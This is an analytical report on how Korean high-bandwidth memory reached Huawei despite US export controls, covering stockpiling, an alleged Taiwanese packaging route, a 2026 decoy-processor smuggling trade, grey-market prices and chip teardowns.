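The drop in Korean chip exports to China after the ban is weaker evidence than it looks. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* reports that exports fell 22.5% year on year in January 2025, to $5.6 billion, and 31.8% in February, largely because of the HBM controls. But January's fall alone was about $1.6 billion, more than Samsung's estimated HBM revenue from China for all of 2024 at the 20% share, so lost HBM sales can explain only a small part of it.

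Two other reports are consistent with a year-end rush. TechPowerUp (2025), citing TrendForce's figures, reports that Samsung began concentrated HBM shipments only toward the end of 2024. Samsung said higher HBM sales helped its memory business reach record revenue in the fourth quarter. Neither report gives the amount of memory that went to China.

The estimate of the total stockpile has better support than the one-month figure. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a full year of its expected production. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs with four stacks each, these chips would need 5.8 million stacks, or 7.8 million if only 75% of packages work, as CSIS's sources estimated. Huawei would have 10.4 million if it received 80% of SemiAnalysis's total of 13 million,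 which is more than a year's supply, but CSIS's sources gave a minimum. A stockpile of around 10 million stacks is therefore credible, and 13 million is possible. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

### How the memory reached Huawei

Huawei could not order HBM directly from Samsung because the special US rule for Huawei had restricted such sales since 2020. Patel and colleagues say Samsung instead sold to Chinese customers who "funneled this inventory to Huawei". CSIS's sources also described purchases from Samsung, "potentially via shell companies" (firms that exist mainly to hide the real buyer). One of Dawn's sources said Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chips, and later teardowns also found Samsung memory in them.

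CSIS calls Huawei's pre-ban stockpiling legal, but the 2020 restrictions still applied to memory that other buyers passed on to Huawei. Whether Samsung broke those restrictions would depend on what it knew about its customers' plans.

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of who held the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes an 80% share for Huawei in its model. Dawn names the start-up Haawking as a recent Samsung customer and Tencent as another buyer, but does not accuse either of reselling to Huawei.

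Samsung declined to comment on the August 2024 story. Particle News' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, says the Korean suppliers maintain that they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. That is compatible with SemiAnalysis's account, in which other Chinese companies bought the HBM. In January 2025 Kim Jae-june, an executive vice president in Samsung's memory division, told investors to expect "temporary restrictions" on HBM sales that quarter, partly because of the US controls and partly because large customers were waiting for improved chips.

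## How did Samsung HBM reportedly pass through Taiwanese firms in 2025?

Since 31 December 2024, Samsung has needed a US licence to sell HBM to a Chinese buyer. On 16 April 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis alleged that Samsung HBM was still reaching China through three Taiwanese companies. They named all three, which makes their account easier to check than most reports of HBM smuggling.

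According to Patel and colleagues, the distributor CoAsia Electronics supplied Samsung's HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a design-service firm. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL join the memory to a cheap logic die made on a 16-nanometre process, much older than the 7-nanometre process used for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could melt the solder, remove the memory and mount it beside their own processors. Patel and colleagues called the shipments "technically allowed", although US rules against evasion could still apply.

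The April article says only that "Chinese companies" could recover the memory. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Patel named Huawei as the recipient but did not explain how the memory got from the importer to Huawei.

### The companies and their answers

Patel and colleagues describe CoAsia as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China. CoAsia buys chips and resells them at a small markup. It had 122 employees and revenue of NT$28.2 billion (about $860 million) in 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *CoAsia Electronics Corp. (TPEX:8096)* (2025), and its gross profit was less than 3% of revenue.

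Even if that is correct, most of the HBM stockpiled before the ban probably didn't pass through CoAsia. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly shipped in the final month at over $1 billion. CoAsia's total revenue for that whole quarter was NT$6.83 billion, or about $208 million, only 7.9% more than a year earlier. Samsung may have sold the memory directly to Chinese customers, as Patel and colleagues suggest in their September 2025 article. Or CoAsia may have recorded only a commission on its HBM sales, in which case its revenue would be a poor guide to how much HBM it handled, both then and in 2025.

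Faraday designs chips for other companies, licenses them ready-made circuit blocks and can arrange manufacturing. In early 2025 it launched a "Fabless OSAT Service" to organise packaging without owning a packaging plant. Faraday is central to the allegation because the company that ordered the packages and shipped them to China would have known who the customer was and how weak the processor was.

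SPIL, which belongs to the much larger Taiwanese packaging group ASE, allegedly assembled the components that Faraday provided. Patel and colleagues don't say whether SPIL knew what would happen to the packages in China, or whether Samsung knew where CoAsia's customers would send the memory.

The account of this route quotes no reply from CoAsia, Faraday, SPIL or Samsung. Samsung has said it no longer does business with Huawei, as the chip-industry forum SemiWiki also reports, but this general statement doesn't settle whether a distributor later resold its memory. Faraday has given investors an ordinary commercial explanation for its growth in early 2025, citing strong mass production and sales of advanced packaging.

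### The rise and fall in revenue

Patel and colleagues don't say how they learned of the route. The evidence they published in April was CoAsia's revenue, which they said had "exploded" since the start of 2025, just after the HBM controls came into force. Faraday's revenue rose sharply in the same quarter.

| Quarter | CoAsia revenue (NT$ billion) | Faraday revenue (NT$ billion) | Faraday gross margin |
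|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | about 7.4 | 2.58 | 46.5% |
| Q4 2024 | 6.83 | 2.95 | 42.8% |
| Q1 2025 | about 14.6 | 7.44 | 20.3% |
| Q2 2025 | about 6.2 (average of Q2 and Q3) | 4.51 | 24.2% |
| Q3 2025 | about 6.2 (average of Q2 and Q3) | 3.24 | 33.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.83 | 2.81 | not given |
| Q1 2026 | 10.2 | 2.59 | not given |

Some of the CoAsia figures are calculated from published revenue figures. Simply Wall St's *CoAsia Electronics 将来の成長* gives revenue of NT$10.2 billion for the first quarter of 2026, down 30% from a year earlier, which implies about NT$14.6 billion for the first quarter of 2025. A later set of Stock Analysis figures shows that first-quarter revenue had grown by NT$7.2 billion in a year. Stock Analysis' *CoAsia Electronics Corp. (TPEX:8096)* (2026) gives NT$34.7 billion for 2025 and NT$7.83 billion for its last quarter, which leaves about NT$12.3 billion for the second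 and third quarters combined.

Faraday's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from, or are derived from, Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025), *Faraday Technology (3035) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025) and *Faraday Technology (3035) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from Simply Wall St's *Faraday Technology 過去の業績*.

CoAsia's revenue roughly doubled in a year, and Faraday's almost tripled. The chip business as a whole was also growing, but much more slowly. WT Microelectronics (2025), another Taiwanese distributor, reported about 28% growth for the same quarter. GUC (2025), a design-service firm that competes with Faraday, grew by 23.4%.

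Faraday's revenue rose NT$4.49 billion from the previous quarter, but its gross profit rose only about NT$0.24 billion, or about 5% of the added revenue. A firm that mainly sells its own design work would keep far more, so Faraday was probably buying expensive parts and reselling them to a customer at a small markup. HBM would fit that description. Quartr also attributes 78.1% of Faraday's mass-production revenue that quarter to high-performance computing and AI.

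CoAsia's additional NT$7.2 billion in sales brought in about NT$0.5 billion of extra gross profit, a margin of 7%, which was more than double its margin for 2024. That could mean it was selling something scarce, though a change in its product mix could have had the same effect.

The two companies' increases don't match exactly. Faraday's cost of sales rose by about NT$4.2 billion from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, so the goods it sold in that quarter can't account for all of CoAsia's extra NT$7.2 billion. Including the second quarter brings Faraday's extra cost to about NT$6.0 billion, so it could have bought most of the additional goods from CoAsia and resold them over several months. But CoAsia may also have sold some of them to other customers, and some of Faraday's extra cost must have been for things CoAsia does not sell, such as logic dies and packaging.

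All of this fits the alleged route, but a company's total revenue does not show which products it sold or where they went. A Taiwanese distributor could legally sell HBM to a design firm building a real AI chip, and the design firm would report much the same jump in revenue and fall in margin. Faraday Technology's *Faraday and Kiwimoore Succeed in 2.5D Packaging Project for Mass Production* (October 2024) described a project of roughly this kind for Kiwimoore, a company that designs chips for connecting processors. 2.5D packaging places chips side by side on an interposer, an arrangement that HBM also needs. Production for Kiwimoore could have contributed to Faraday's growth in early 2025, but Faraday did not break down its revenue by customer in these results.

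SPIL's role can't be checked in this way, because the work would be too small to see in the accounts of its parent, ASE. If SPIL packaged a million stacks, four to a package, and charged $50 a package, it would earn $12.5 million. GuruFocus' *ASE Technology Holding Co., Ltd. Announces Monthly Net Revenues* (2025) puts ASE's revenue for March 2025 alone at $1.64 billion.

### How many stacks could have moved?

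If CoAsia recorded the full value of its HBM sales, its revenue gives a rough upper limit on the number of stacks. The calculation below uses the March 2025 exchange rate of about NT$32.8 to the dollar and the stockpile estimates' two prices per stack, $143 and $240.

For Faraday, the calculation assumes that 80% of the rise in its cost of sales since the fourth quarter of 2024 was for memory. The 80% is a guess, but AI Frontiers estimates that memory makes up half the cost of an ordinary AI chip, and the share should be higher in a package with a cheap 16-nanometre die.

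| Basis for the calculation | Value of memory | Stacks at $143 | Stacks at $240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAsia's entire growth in Q1 2025 over Q1 2024 | $219 million | 1.5 million | 0.9 million |
| CoAsia's growth beyond WT Microelectronics' 28% | $156 million | 1.1 million | 0.7 million |
| 80% of Faraday's extra costs, Q1 2025 | $103 million | 0.7 million | 0.4 million |
| 80% of Faraday's extra costs, Q1 and Q2 2025 | $146 million | 1.0 million | 0.6 million |

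The Faraday figures are the better guide because memory following the alleged route had to pass through Faraday. They suggest an upper limit of between 400,000 and 1 million stacks, assuming that all of Faraday's unusual growth came from the scheme. If the growth came from ordinary customers, the correct number could be zero. Buyers may also have had to pay much more for HBM after the ban, in which case the same money would have bought fewer stacks.

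If 80% of packages work, the Faraday range would be enough for about 43,000 to 102,000 Ascend 910Cs. Buyers would also damage some stacks while removing them. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, so the route could have been useful to it. But even a million stacks would be only about 8% of the 13 million that SemiAnalysis says China obtained.

It is unclear whether SemiAnalysis includes this memory in the 13 million stacks. The April article describes all 13 million as stockpiled before any ban, but this memory, up to a million stacks, would fit within the 1.6 million that the September article attributes to other suppliers and routes. If SemiAnalysis counted the Taiwanese route there, the pre-ban stockpile must have been smaller than first reported.

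### Were the packages made to come apart?

HBM is hard to salvage from an ordinary AI chip. Solder bumps attach each HBM stack to the interposer, and the manufacturer normally fills the gaps between the bumps with a hard resin to keep the joints from cracking as the chip heats and cools. Removing a stack requires melting the solder and breaking the resin without overheating the memory or tearing off its contacts.

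Patel and colleagues think the packages avoided this problem. They suggest the packages used "very weak low-temperature solder bumps", and say SPIL packaged the memory only "in the loosest way possible". This would make sense technically, because some solders containing bismuth melt at about 140°C, while the usual lead-free kinds need around 220°C, so a buyer could free the stacks with much less heat. Leaving out the resin would make removal even easier. Such a package might not last years in a data centre, but that wouldn't matter if it was only meant to get the memory to China.

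However, Patel and colleagues introduce the idea with "we think". They don't report examining a package or speaking to anyone who had taken one apart, and the revenue figures are not evidence either way. A laboratory could test the claim fairly easily by measuring the solder's melting point and checking for resin. It could also examine the logic die, since a die without the circuits to use the memory beside it would be hard to explain as a real product.

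SemiAnalysis has described the logic die inconsistently. In April it called the die a "cheap 16nm logic die", which could be a working chip with low performance. In September, Patel and colleagues wrote that CoAsia and Faraday had supplied "non-functional chips with HBM". If the September description is right, the packages would probably have failed the dominant-function test, which would undermine the earlier statement that the exports were technically allowed.

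SemiAnalysis says it disclosed the route privately in late January 2025, about eight weeks after the US announced the HBM controls. A foundry usually needs two months or more to make a batch of 16-nanometre wafers, and packaging takes further time, so the participants must have ordered the dies before they saw the rule, used an existing chip or used dummy silicon that was quicker to make. Chinese buyers had expected HBM controls for months, so they may have prepared early. But nobody outside the US government would have known that the rule would exempt HBM packaged with a processor, so a package designed in 2024 may originally have been meant for ordinary use.

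Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights found Samsung parts and an older generation of HBM in Huawei's 910C processors. This does little to show where the HBM came from, because a stack from the 2024 stockpile would look much the same as one removed from a Faraday package unless it carried a manufacturing date or traces of an earlier mounting.

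### Did the route close after SemiAnalysis exposed it?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they thought the shipments had stopped because SemiAnalysis had exposed them, "both privately in late January and publicly later". Their evidence was that revenue had returned to normal. They added that other sources of smuggled HBM could still exist.

The surge ended. CoAsia's average revenue in the second and third quarters was lower than in the last quarter before the ban. Faraday's revenue fell more slowly, and in the second quarter it was still 53% above its level at the end of 2024. One would expect this order if CoAsia stopped supplying memory first and Faraday then sold what it had left. The private disclosure apparently did not stop the trade immediately, since Patel and colleagues wrote in April that banned HBM was "still being re-exported to China".

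The surge ended after the disclosure, but the timing is only weak evidence that the disclosure was the cause. One large customer may have received everything it ordered, whether or not the order was part of a smuggling scheme. Samsung may also have had little HBM2E left to sell, as it had been moving production to newer memory. BIS introduced stricter checks on foundries and packaging houses in January 2025, which could have made SPIL or Faraday more cautious even without any publicity.

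CoAsia's customers may instead have bought ordinary memory early, perhaps to get ahead of American tariffs. If so, they should have bought less later in the year. CoAsia's revenue for the last three quarters of 2025 was about NT$0.7 billion lower than in the same period of 2024, a drop only a tenth the size of the first-quarter increase. Early buying could therefore explain only a small part of the surge, unless strong growth in underlying demand offset a larger drop later in the year.

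The trade could also have moved to other companies. After SemiAnalysis named CoAsia and Faraday, anyone still buying HBM for China had good reason to switch, preferably to private firms that don't publish their revenue. CoAsia's and Faraday's sales would then return to normal even if the same amount of memory kept reaching China.

SemiAnalysis has an interest in how people judge the episode. It sells research on chip supply chains, and SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook Sample* (2026) advertises a data product that tracks Korean HBM exports and the Taiwanese server industry. Having found a smuggling route in company accounts, and closed it by publishing them, would help the firm sell that research. The firm also campaigns for tighter controls. It wrote in its September article that "by no means should HBM be allowed to be shipped into China", and Patel told ChinaTalk that he would be happy to advise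 the Trump administration. These interests don't make the allegation false, and SemiAnalysis risked public contradiction by naming listed companies. But two companies' revenue is not enough evidence for its claim to have ended the trade.

CoAsia's revenue rose again to NT$10.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 30% more than in the previous quarter, while Faraday's continued to fall. SemiAnalysis had reported strong demand for ordinary memory as well as HBM, along with shrinking DRAM inventories in Taiwan. Those conditions could raise a Samsung distributor's revenue even if it sold no HBM to smugglers, so CoAsia's increase alone doesn't show that the route had reopened.

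## How does HBM reach China on cheap processors in 2026?

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis thought that Samsung memory had stopped reaching China on cheap packages from Taiwan. In February 2026, AI Frontiers still described the loophole as apparently contained, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. On 2 November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described smugglers attaching newer memory to decoy processors and said the technique had "begun to catch on".

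Almost everything public about this route comes from that one investigation. TechRadar, Tom's Hardware, The Next Web and several Korean newspapers retold it within two days, so their reports aren't independent confirmation. The best separate evidence is about prices and comes from sources who spoke to Reuters two months earlier.

### From the design firm to the workshop

The route starts with a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre to buy. The technology site Wccftech, cited by TechRadar, describes the firm's owner as a man in his 40s who speaks Chinese and Korean and has a background in the Korean chip industry. The processors give him a reason to order HBM in volume. Accelerator designers need several stacks for each chip, so an order for thousands doesn't look strange by itself.

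Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia then join Samsung and SK Hynix memory to the processors. The finished packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code, and the co-packaged exclusion may allow them to ship without a licence.

According to Stan, couriers and daily commuters take the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat the packages to loosen the solder, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp. TechRadar, citing the Korean newspaper Seoul Economic Daily, reports high failure rates, but neither gives a number.

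Most of the surviving memory goes to Huawei's customers, according to 한 (2026, *“삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래”…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*). One broker in their 20s told The Information that the work was a contribution to the homeland and was not smuggling (서, 2026, *“韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지*).

A smuggler who orders memory from South Korea was more worried. He said several competitors now used his route, which made it easier for regulators to find, and he expected both South Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement. He planned to sell most of his stake in his company in 2027. If he is right about the competitors, closing his company would not end the trade.

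### How the route differs from the 2025 case

The basic idea is the same as in the route that SemiAnalysis described in April 2025, but most of the details have changed.

| | Route alleged in 2025 | Route reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Samsung HBM2E | Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, including HBM3E |
| Firm ordering the packages | Faraday, a listed Taiwanese company | An unnamed design firm |
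| Packaging | SPIL, in Taiwan | Firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia |
| Entry into China | Shipped as packaged chips | Shipped to Hong Kong as processors, then carried over the border by hand |
| Published evidence | Company revenue | Interviews with smugglers, Huawei customers and others who know its supply chain |

The change in memory matters most for Huawei, because HBM2E is too slow for its newer decode chips. A route that delivers HBM3E provides memory that was mostly unavailable from the old stockpile.

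The trade is harder to trace when it spans more countries. SemiAnalysis could point to a jump in sales at two listed companies, whose figures are public, but nobody can look up the sales of an unnamed firm. If the smuggler also splits orders among packaging firms in several countries, each firm sees only part of the business.

The shipping is also more concealed than before. SemiAnalysis described Faraday simply shipping the packages to China. In the 2026 account, a declared shipment goes only as far as Hong Kong, and the last leg is hidden.

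Faraday had earlier denied breaking export rules or having any ties to Huawei, and its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that it was "impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering". TechRadar points out that The Information's sources describe workshops doing exactly that. If they are telling the truth, Wang's statement was too strong as a general claim, but it could still be true of Faraday's own packages, because how easily a stack comes off depends on how the packaging house attached it. The reported breakage also suggests that Wang was right that desoldering is difficult.

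### Where a lawful export may become smuggling

"Is it smuggling if it's technically legal?" asks Tom's Hardware. The answer differs from one stage to the next.

The memory maker's sale to a non-Chinese design firm and the packaging can both be lawful if the memory maker and the packaging house don't know where the memory is going. The smuggler knows the plan from the start, so the US rule against evasion could apply to him at every stage.

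The shipment to Hong Kong matters most under US law because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The memory has therefore legally reached China before a courier handles it. The exporter needed a licence for that shipment unless the package qualified for the co-packaged exclusion. TechRadar doubts that it qualifies because nearly all of the package's value lies in its memory, but the exclusion depends on the package's function, not its value.

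A package that qualifies could still need a licence under the separate US rule for Huawei if the smuggler knows the memory will end up in an Ascend accelerator.

People who carry the packages over the border in luggage risk prosecution in Hong Kong, which has a separate customs system from mainland China and punishes undeclared exports whether or not American law restricts the goods. Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026) reports that in July officers found about 225,000 chips in a private car at the Shenzhen Bay crossing. They arrested the driver and a passenger, and both men face a charge of attempting to export unmanifested cargo. The maximum penalty is a fine of HK$2 million and seven years in prison.

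The seized chips were almost certainly not HBM. Customs valued the load at about $790,000, or $3.50 a chip. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted, that sum would buy fewer than 200 stacks of HBM3E. The seizure still shows that people move chips across this border by car and that Hong Kong treats it as a crime.

A company with a lawful processor could declare it and send it to Shenzhen by truck. Smugglers who carry it by hand instead may distrust its classification or want no record of who received it. They may also have the more ordinary motive of avoiding Chinese import tax. It isn't clear from the published accounts which motive applies.

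Once a workshop removes the memory from a processor, the memory is a controlled item again, and reselling it within China requires a US licence. US officials have little means of enforcing this in Shenzhen, and selling export-controlled chips is not illegal under Chinese law, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes.

### Huawei's request to its customers

The Information also reported that Huawei had told some customers what memory would be in its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT. Stan writes that the chip "will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory". 서 cites people familiar with Huawei's supply chain and uses a Korean phrase closer to "a considerable part". Only "largely" implies more than half, so it would be unwise to turn either phrase into a percentage.

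Huawei also asked some buyers of its AI chips to find the memory themselves, because it could not buy directly from the Korean companies. This suggests that Huawei is short of memory, since it would otherwise have little reason to send customers to brokers, who charge high prices and may deliver damaged goods. The arrangement also moves the cost and much of the legal risk to the customer.

ServerNews lists 288 GB of memory for the 960DT, which could come from eight 36 GB stacks or twelve 24 GB stacks. At the broker's price of $4,000 per stack, a customer would pay $32,000 or $48,000 for the memory in one accelerator. If Huawei again puts eight accelerators in a server, each server would need 64 or 96 stacks, worth $256,000 or $384,000.

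Publicly, however, Huawei says its current-generation 950DT uses a proprietary HBM called HiZQ 2.0, but it has not explained where or how the memory is made, as Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) notes. The two statements concern different chips, so they could both be true. Huawei may have enough of its own memory for early 950DT production but too little for the 960DT, which has twice the capacity. "Proprietary" could also mean that Huawei designed the stack around another company's DRAM.

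### The Korean companies' replies and the gaps in the evidence

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. SK Hynix said it follows both American and Korean rules and has not supplied Huawei since 2020. These replies are consistent with the reported route, in which the companies would be selling to a design firm that presents itself as a normal customer. SK Hynix could truthfully deny supplying Huawei even if its memory ended up there. Neither company said in its reply how closely it examines a small customer that orders expensive memory for a very weak processor.

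Samsung and SK Hynix have a practical reason to look more closely. In 2024, TSMC silicon turned up in a Huawei product. The US government investigated and then ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China, according to 한. The Information suggested that the two memory makers could face similar scrutiny.

TechRadar complained that the investigation "leans heavily on anonymous dealers" and contained no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. This is a serious weakness because the account would fit a trade of a few thousand stacks a year, too small to affect Huawei much, or one of several hundred thousand, large enough to affect it. The Information said the full extent of the trade was unclear.

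Anonymous smugglers may also have reasons to mislead. A broker gains if buyers believe that the going price is $4,000, and an owner who wants to sell his company gains if it looks profitable. But the same people volunteered that many stacks break and that the route has become crowded and risky, which doesn't help them sell. The Information also spoke to Huawei customers, who have no obvious interest in exaggerating prices. The existence of the route is therefore credible, but its size is unknown.

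### What the prices show

The broker in Shenzhen put the November 2026 price of a single "HBM3E unit", which TechRadar takes to mean one stack, at about $4,000. A year earlier, such a unit sold in China for several hundred dollars.

The earlier price is plausible, because at Epoch AI's assumed $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack would cost $360 and a 36 GB stack $540. The new price works out to $111 to $167 per gigabyte, or 7 to 11 times that assumption. Only one person gave the new price, but Reuters had reported in September, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Chinese chipmakers increasingly relied on grey-market HBM and typically paid several times what buyers elsewhere did.

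The same people said the prices of finished accelerators had risen sharply. In the table below, the July prices for the 950DT are calculated from the increase Reuters reported, and the dollar figures for the other two chips use the same exchange rate as Reuters' 950DT price.

| Accelerator | Earlier price (yuan) | Price in September 2026 (yuan) | Increase | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 167,000–208,000 (July) | above 250,000 ($37,255) | 20–50% | 144 GB, HBM of Huawei's own according to Huawei |
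| 910C | about 90,000 (start of year) | above 110,000 (about $16,400) | about 22% | 128 GB in eight stacks, consistent with HBM2E |
| 950PR | about 60,000 (start of year) | above 80,000 (about $11,900) | about 33% | 128 GB, possibly not HBM |

The 950DT price gives a rough test of the broker's figure. If Huawei had to buy all 144 GB on the grey market, it would need six 24 GB stacks for $24,000 or four 36 GB stacks for $16,000. If 80% of packages work, the memory for each working accelerator would cost $30,000 or $20,000. The broker did not say which capacity the price was for, and a 36 GB stack probably costs more than a 24 GB one, so the $16,000 and $20,000 figures are probably too low.

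With 24 GB stacks and normal packaging losses, memory alone would take up about 80% of the quoted price, leaving little for two logic dies, packaging, the rest of the card and a profit. With 36 GB stacks the share would be 54%, which is high but possible. So Huawei could just about sell a 950DT at this price with grey-market memory, but it more likely pays less than the grey-market price for much of its supply. It may get a volume discount, hold older stock or make some of the memory itself, as it says it does.

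The 910C's eight stacks of HBM would cost $32,000 at $4,000 each, about twice the price of the whole board. Huawei must therefore be paying far less for them, which would make sense if they are an older, cheaper generation from the pre-ban stockpile.

Other Chinese companies have also raised prices. Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing, was quoting prices 20% to 30% higher than two months earlier for its next accelerator, provisionally called the 690. Reuters' sources described similar increases at the smaller firms MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not announced any price rise and that investors should rely on its official disclosures, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. Its statement did not directly deny the Reuters report, which was about private quotes to customers.

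The same article cites the Chinese broker Guohai Securities as saying the 690 has 196 GB of HBM3. Eight 24 GB stacks would provide 192 GB, so each chip probably needs about eight. If Guohai is right, Huawei and Cambricon both want memory newer than HBM2E, and smugglers can supply memory for more than one chipmaker's products.

High prices also make a wasteful removal process worthwhile. A smuggler who buys stacks for $1,000 each and sells them for $4,000 recovers what he paid for the memory even if three in four break, though he must also pay for packaging and transport. When HBM3E sold for several hundred dollars in China, smugglers had almost no margin to cover such losses. This may be why the technique began to spread in 2026, more than a year after the rule that made it possible.

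### How much of the price comes from the ban?

The ban alone cannot explain the rise to $4,000. According to the broker, HBM3E was still selling in China for several hundred dollars about ten months after the ban took effect, so something else must have changed in the following year.

The world shortage of memory is an obvious possible explanation for the Chinese price rises, which Reuters presents as a local effect of it. AI companies everywhere are competing for HBM. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in June 2026 that new supply depended on factories that take a long time to build. Micron expects the memory market to stay tight beyond 2027.

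Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably contains no HBM, yet its price rose by about a third in eight months. If Epoch AI is right, expensive HBM3E can't be the direct cause. More likely causes are the rising price of ordinary memory and strong demand for any Chinese accelerator. One of Reuters' sources said Iluvatar had doubled its planned shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips this year and had given it some that were meant for Iluvatar's own use. Suppliers facing such strong demand can raise prices even if their costs stay the same.

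Isolating the ban's effect requires comparing prices inside and outside China at the same time, because a world shortage raises both, while a ban on sales to China raises only the Chinese price. Reuters' phrase "several times" is too vague for an exact calculation, but if it means three to five times, a stack that costs $4,000 in China would cost roughly $800 to $1,330 elsewhere. The remaining $2,700 to $3,200 would pay for smuggling, including broken stacks, decoy processors, couriers and the profits of everyone involved.

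By this reckoning the ban accounts for most of the current price, even though the shortage probably started the increase. The two effects make each other worse. In a shortage, memory makers reserve their output for large customers with long contracts. Chinese chipmakers can't sign such contracts, so they compete for diverted memory, and less is diverted when every legitimate buyer wants more. Chinese demand for HBM3E was probably also lower in 2025, when Huawei was mostly building 910Cs from stockpiled HBM2E. As that stock runs down and production moves to newer chips, more buyers need memory that only smugglers can deliver.

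A high Chinese price is therefore ambiguous evidence about smuggling. It shows that the ban is hurting Chinese buyers, who would not pay several times the world price if they had an easier source. But it also draws more people into the trade, as the worried smuggler noticed.

### HBM inside finished accelerators

Smuggled Nvidia accelerators also carry HBM into China, and this trade is much better documented than the trade in decoy processors. Epoch AI used US indictments and press investigations to estimate that smugglers had moved accelerators equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central estimate for the number of physical chips is 466,000. At five to eight HBM stacks each, the range for common Nvidia models, those chips would hold about 2.3 to 3.7 million stacks.

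That memory helps Chinese AI companies, but Chinese chipmakers can't use it unless someone removes it from the processors. The trade that Epoch AI describes is in working chips and servers, probably because they are too expensive to buy just for their memory. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI estimates that this included about 80,000 chips, at about $31,000 each including a share of the server, and assumes that half were B200s, a Blackwell model with eight HBM3E stacks.

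At $4,000 a stack, the memory in a B200 would be worth $32,000, roughly its original price. But Epoch AI says smuggled accelerators can resell for one and a half to two times their original price, or about $47,000 to $62,000 for a B200. A dealer who broke up a working B200 would lose money even if every stack survived, and a normal accelerator is harder to dismantle than a package designed to be taken apart. The hardware prices are from 2025 and the memory price is from 2026, so the gap may have changed, but accelerators have also become scarcer in China.

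A broken accelerator has little value except for its parts, but eight intact stacks would be worth up to $32,000 to someone who could remove them. The same applies to the accelerators that the United States now licenses for China. An H200 carries six HBM3E stacks, worth $24,000 at the broker's price, but its owner would have little reason to strip it while it works.

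## What have teardowns of Ascend accelerators found?

A teardown, in which a laboratory takes an accelerator apart and identifies its components, is more direct evidence of whose memory Huawei uses than company revenue or interviews with smugglers. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025 and found logic dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the newer 950 series, so the origin of its memory remains uncertain.

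### How a laboratory identifies a chip

Technicians usually X-ray an accelerator's sealed package to see how many dies it contains and where they sit. They then remove the lid and resin with heat, acid or grinding, and photograph the silicon under a microscope. Chipmakers often put a company name or part number on the die, which may be enough to identify it.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes in unusual detail a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip. Laboratories use much the same methods on accelerators. One version of the chip contained two stacks of four DRAM dies with a Samsung marking, and the team used the part number to identify them as LPDDR5X. Some samples of another version contained Samsung memory, and others contained CXMT memory. To check the CXMT parts, the team measured the dies with a three-dimensional X-ray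 scan and found that their size was consistent with the known storage density of a CXMT process.

A logic die may carry only its designer's name, so the laboratory must work out which foundry made it. Technicians cut a thin slice and measure the transistors with an electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin with a MediaTek phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The table gives the distance between neighbouring transistor gates and the height of a standard cell, a small block that designers use to build circuits. The N+2 gate distance is calculated from the 9.5% reduction that Ahmad and Wagner report.

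| Process | Distance between gates | Cell height |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm |

A laboratory can tell SMIC's N+3 process from TSMC's N6 by the cell height but not by the distance between gates. It therefore needs several measurements and a reference chip whose maker it already knows.

A cross-section of an HBM stack shows how many DRAM layers sit above the base die and how the vertical vias connect them. The size and layout of the dies, and any markings on them, point to a maker and generation. Reference parts are easy to get from products on open sale, such as AMD's accelerators.

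### The 910B and 910C results

TechInsights (2025) says it analysed the packaging and dies of the 910B in 2024. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs and that "every single one used TSMC dies". It did not say how many chips they had acquired. TechInsights did not announce until 25 August that it had received a 910C and completed its first analyses, which it released to subscribers. SemiAnalysis may have known about unpublished work, but its statement is too vague to count as a second teardown.

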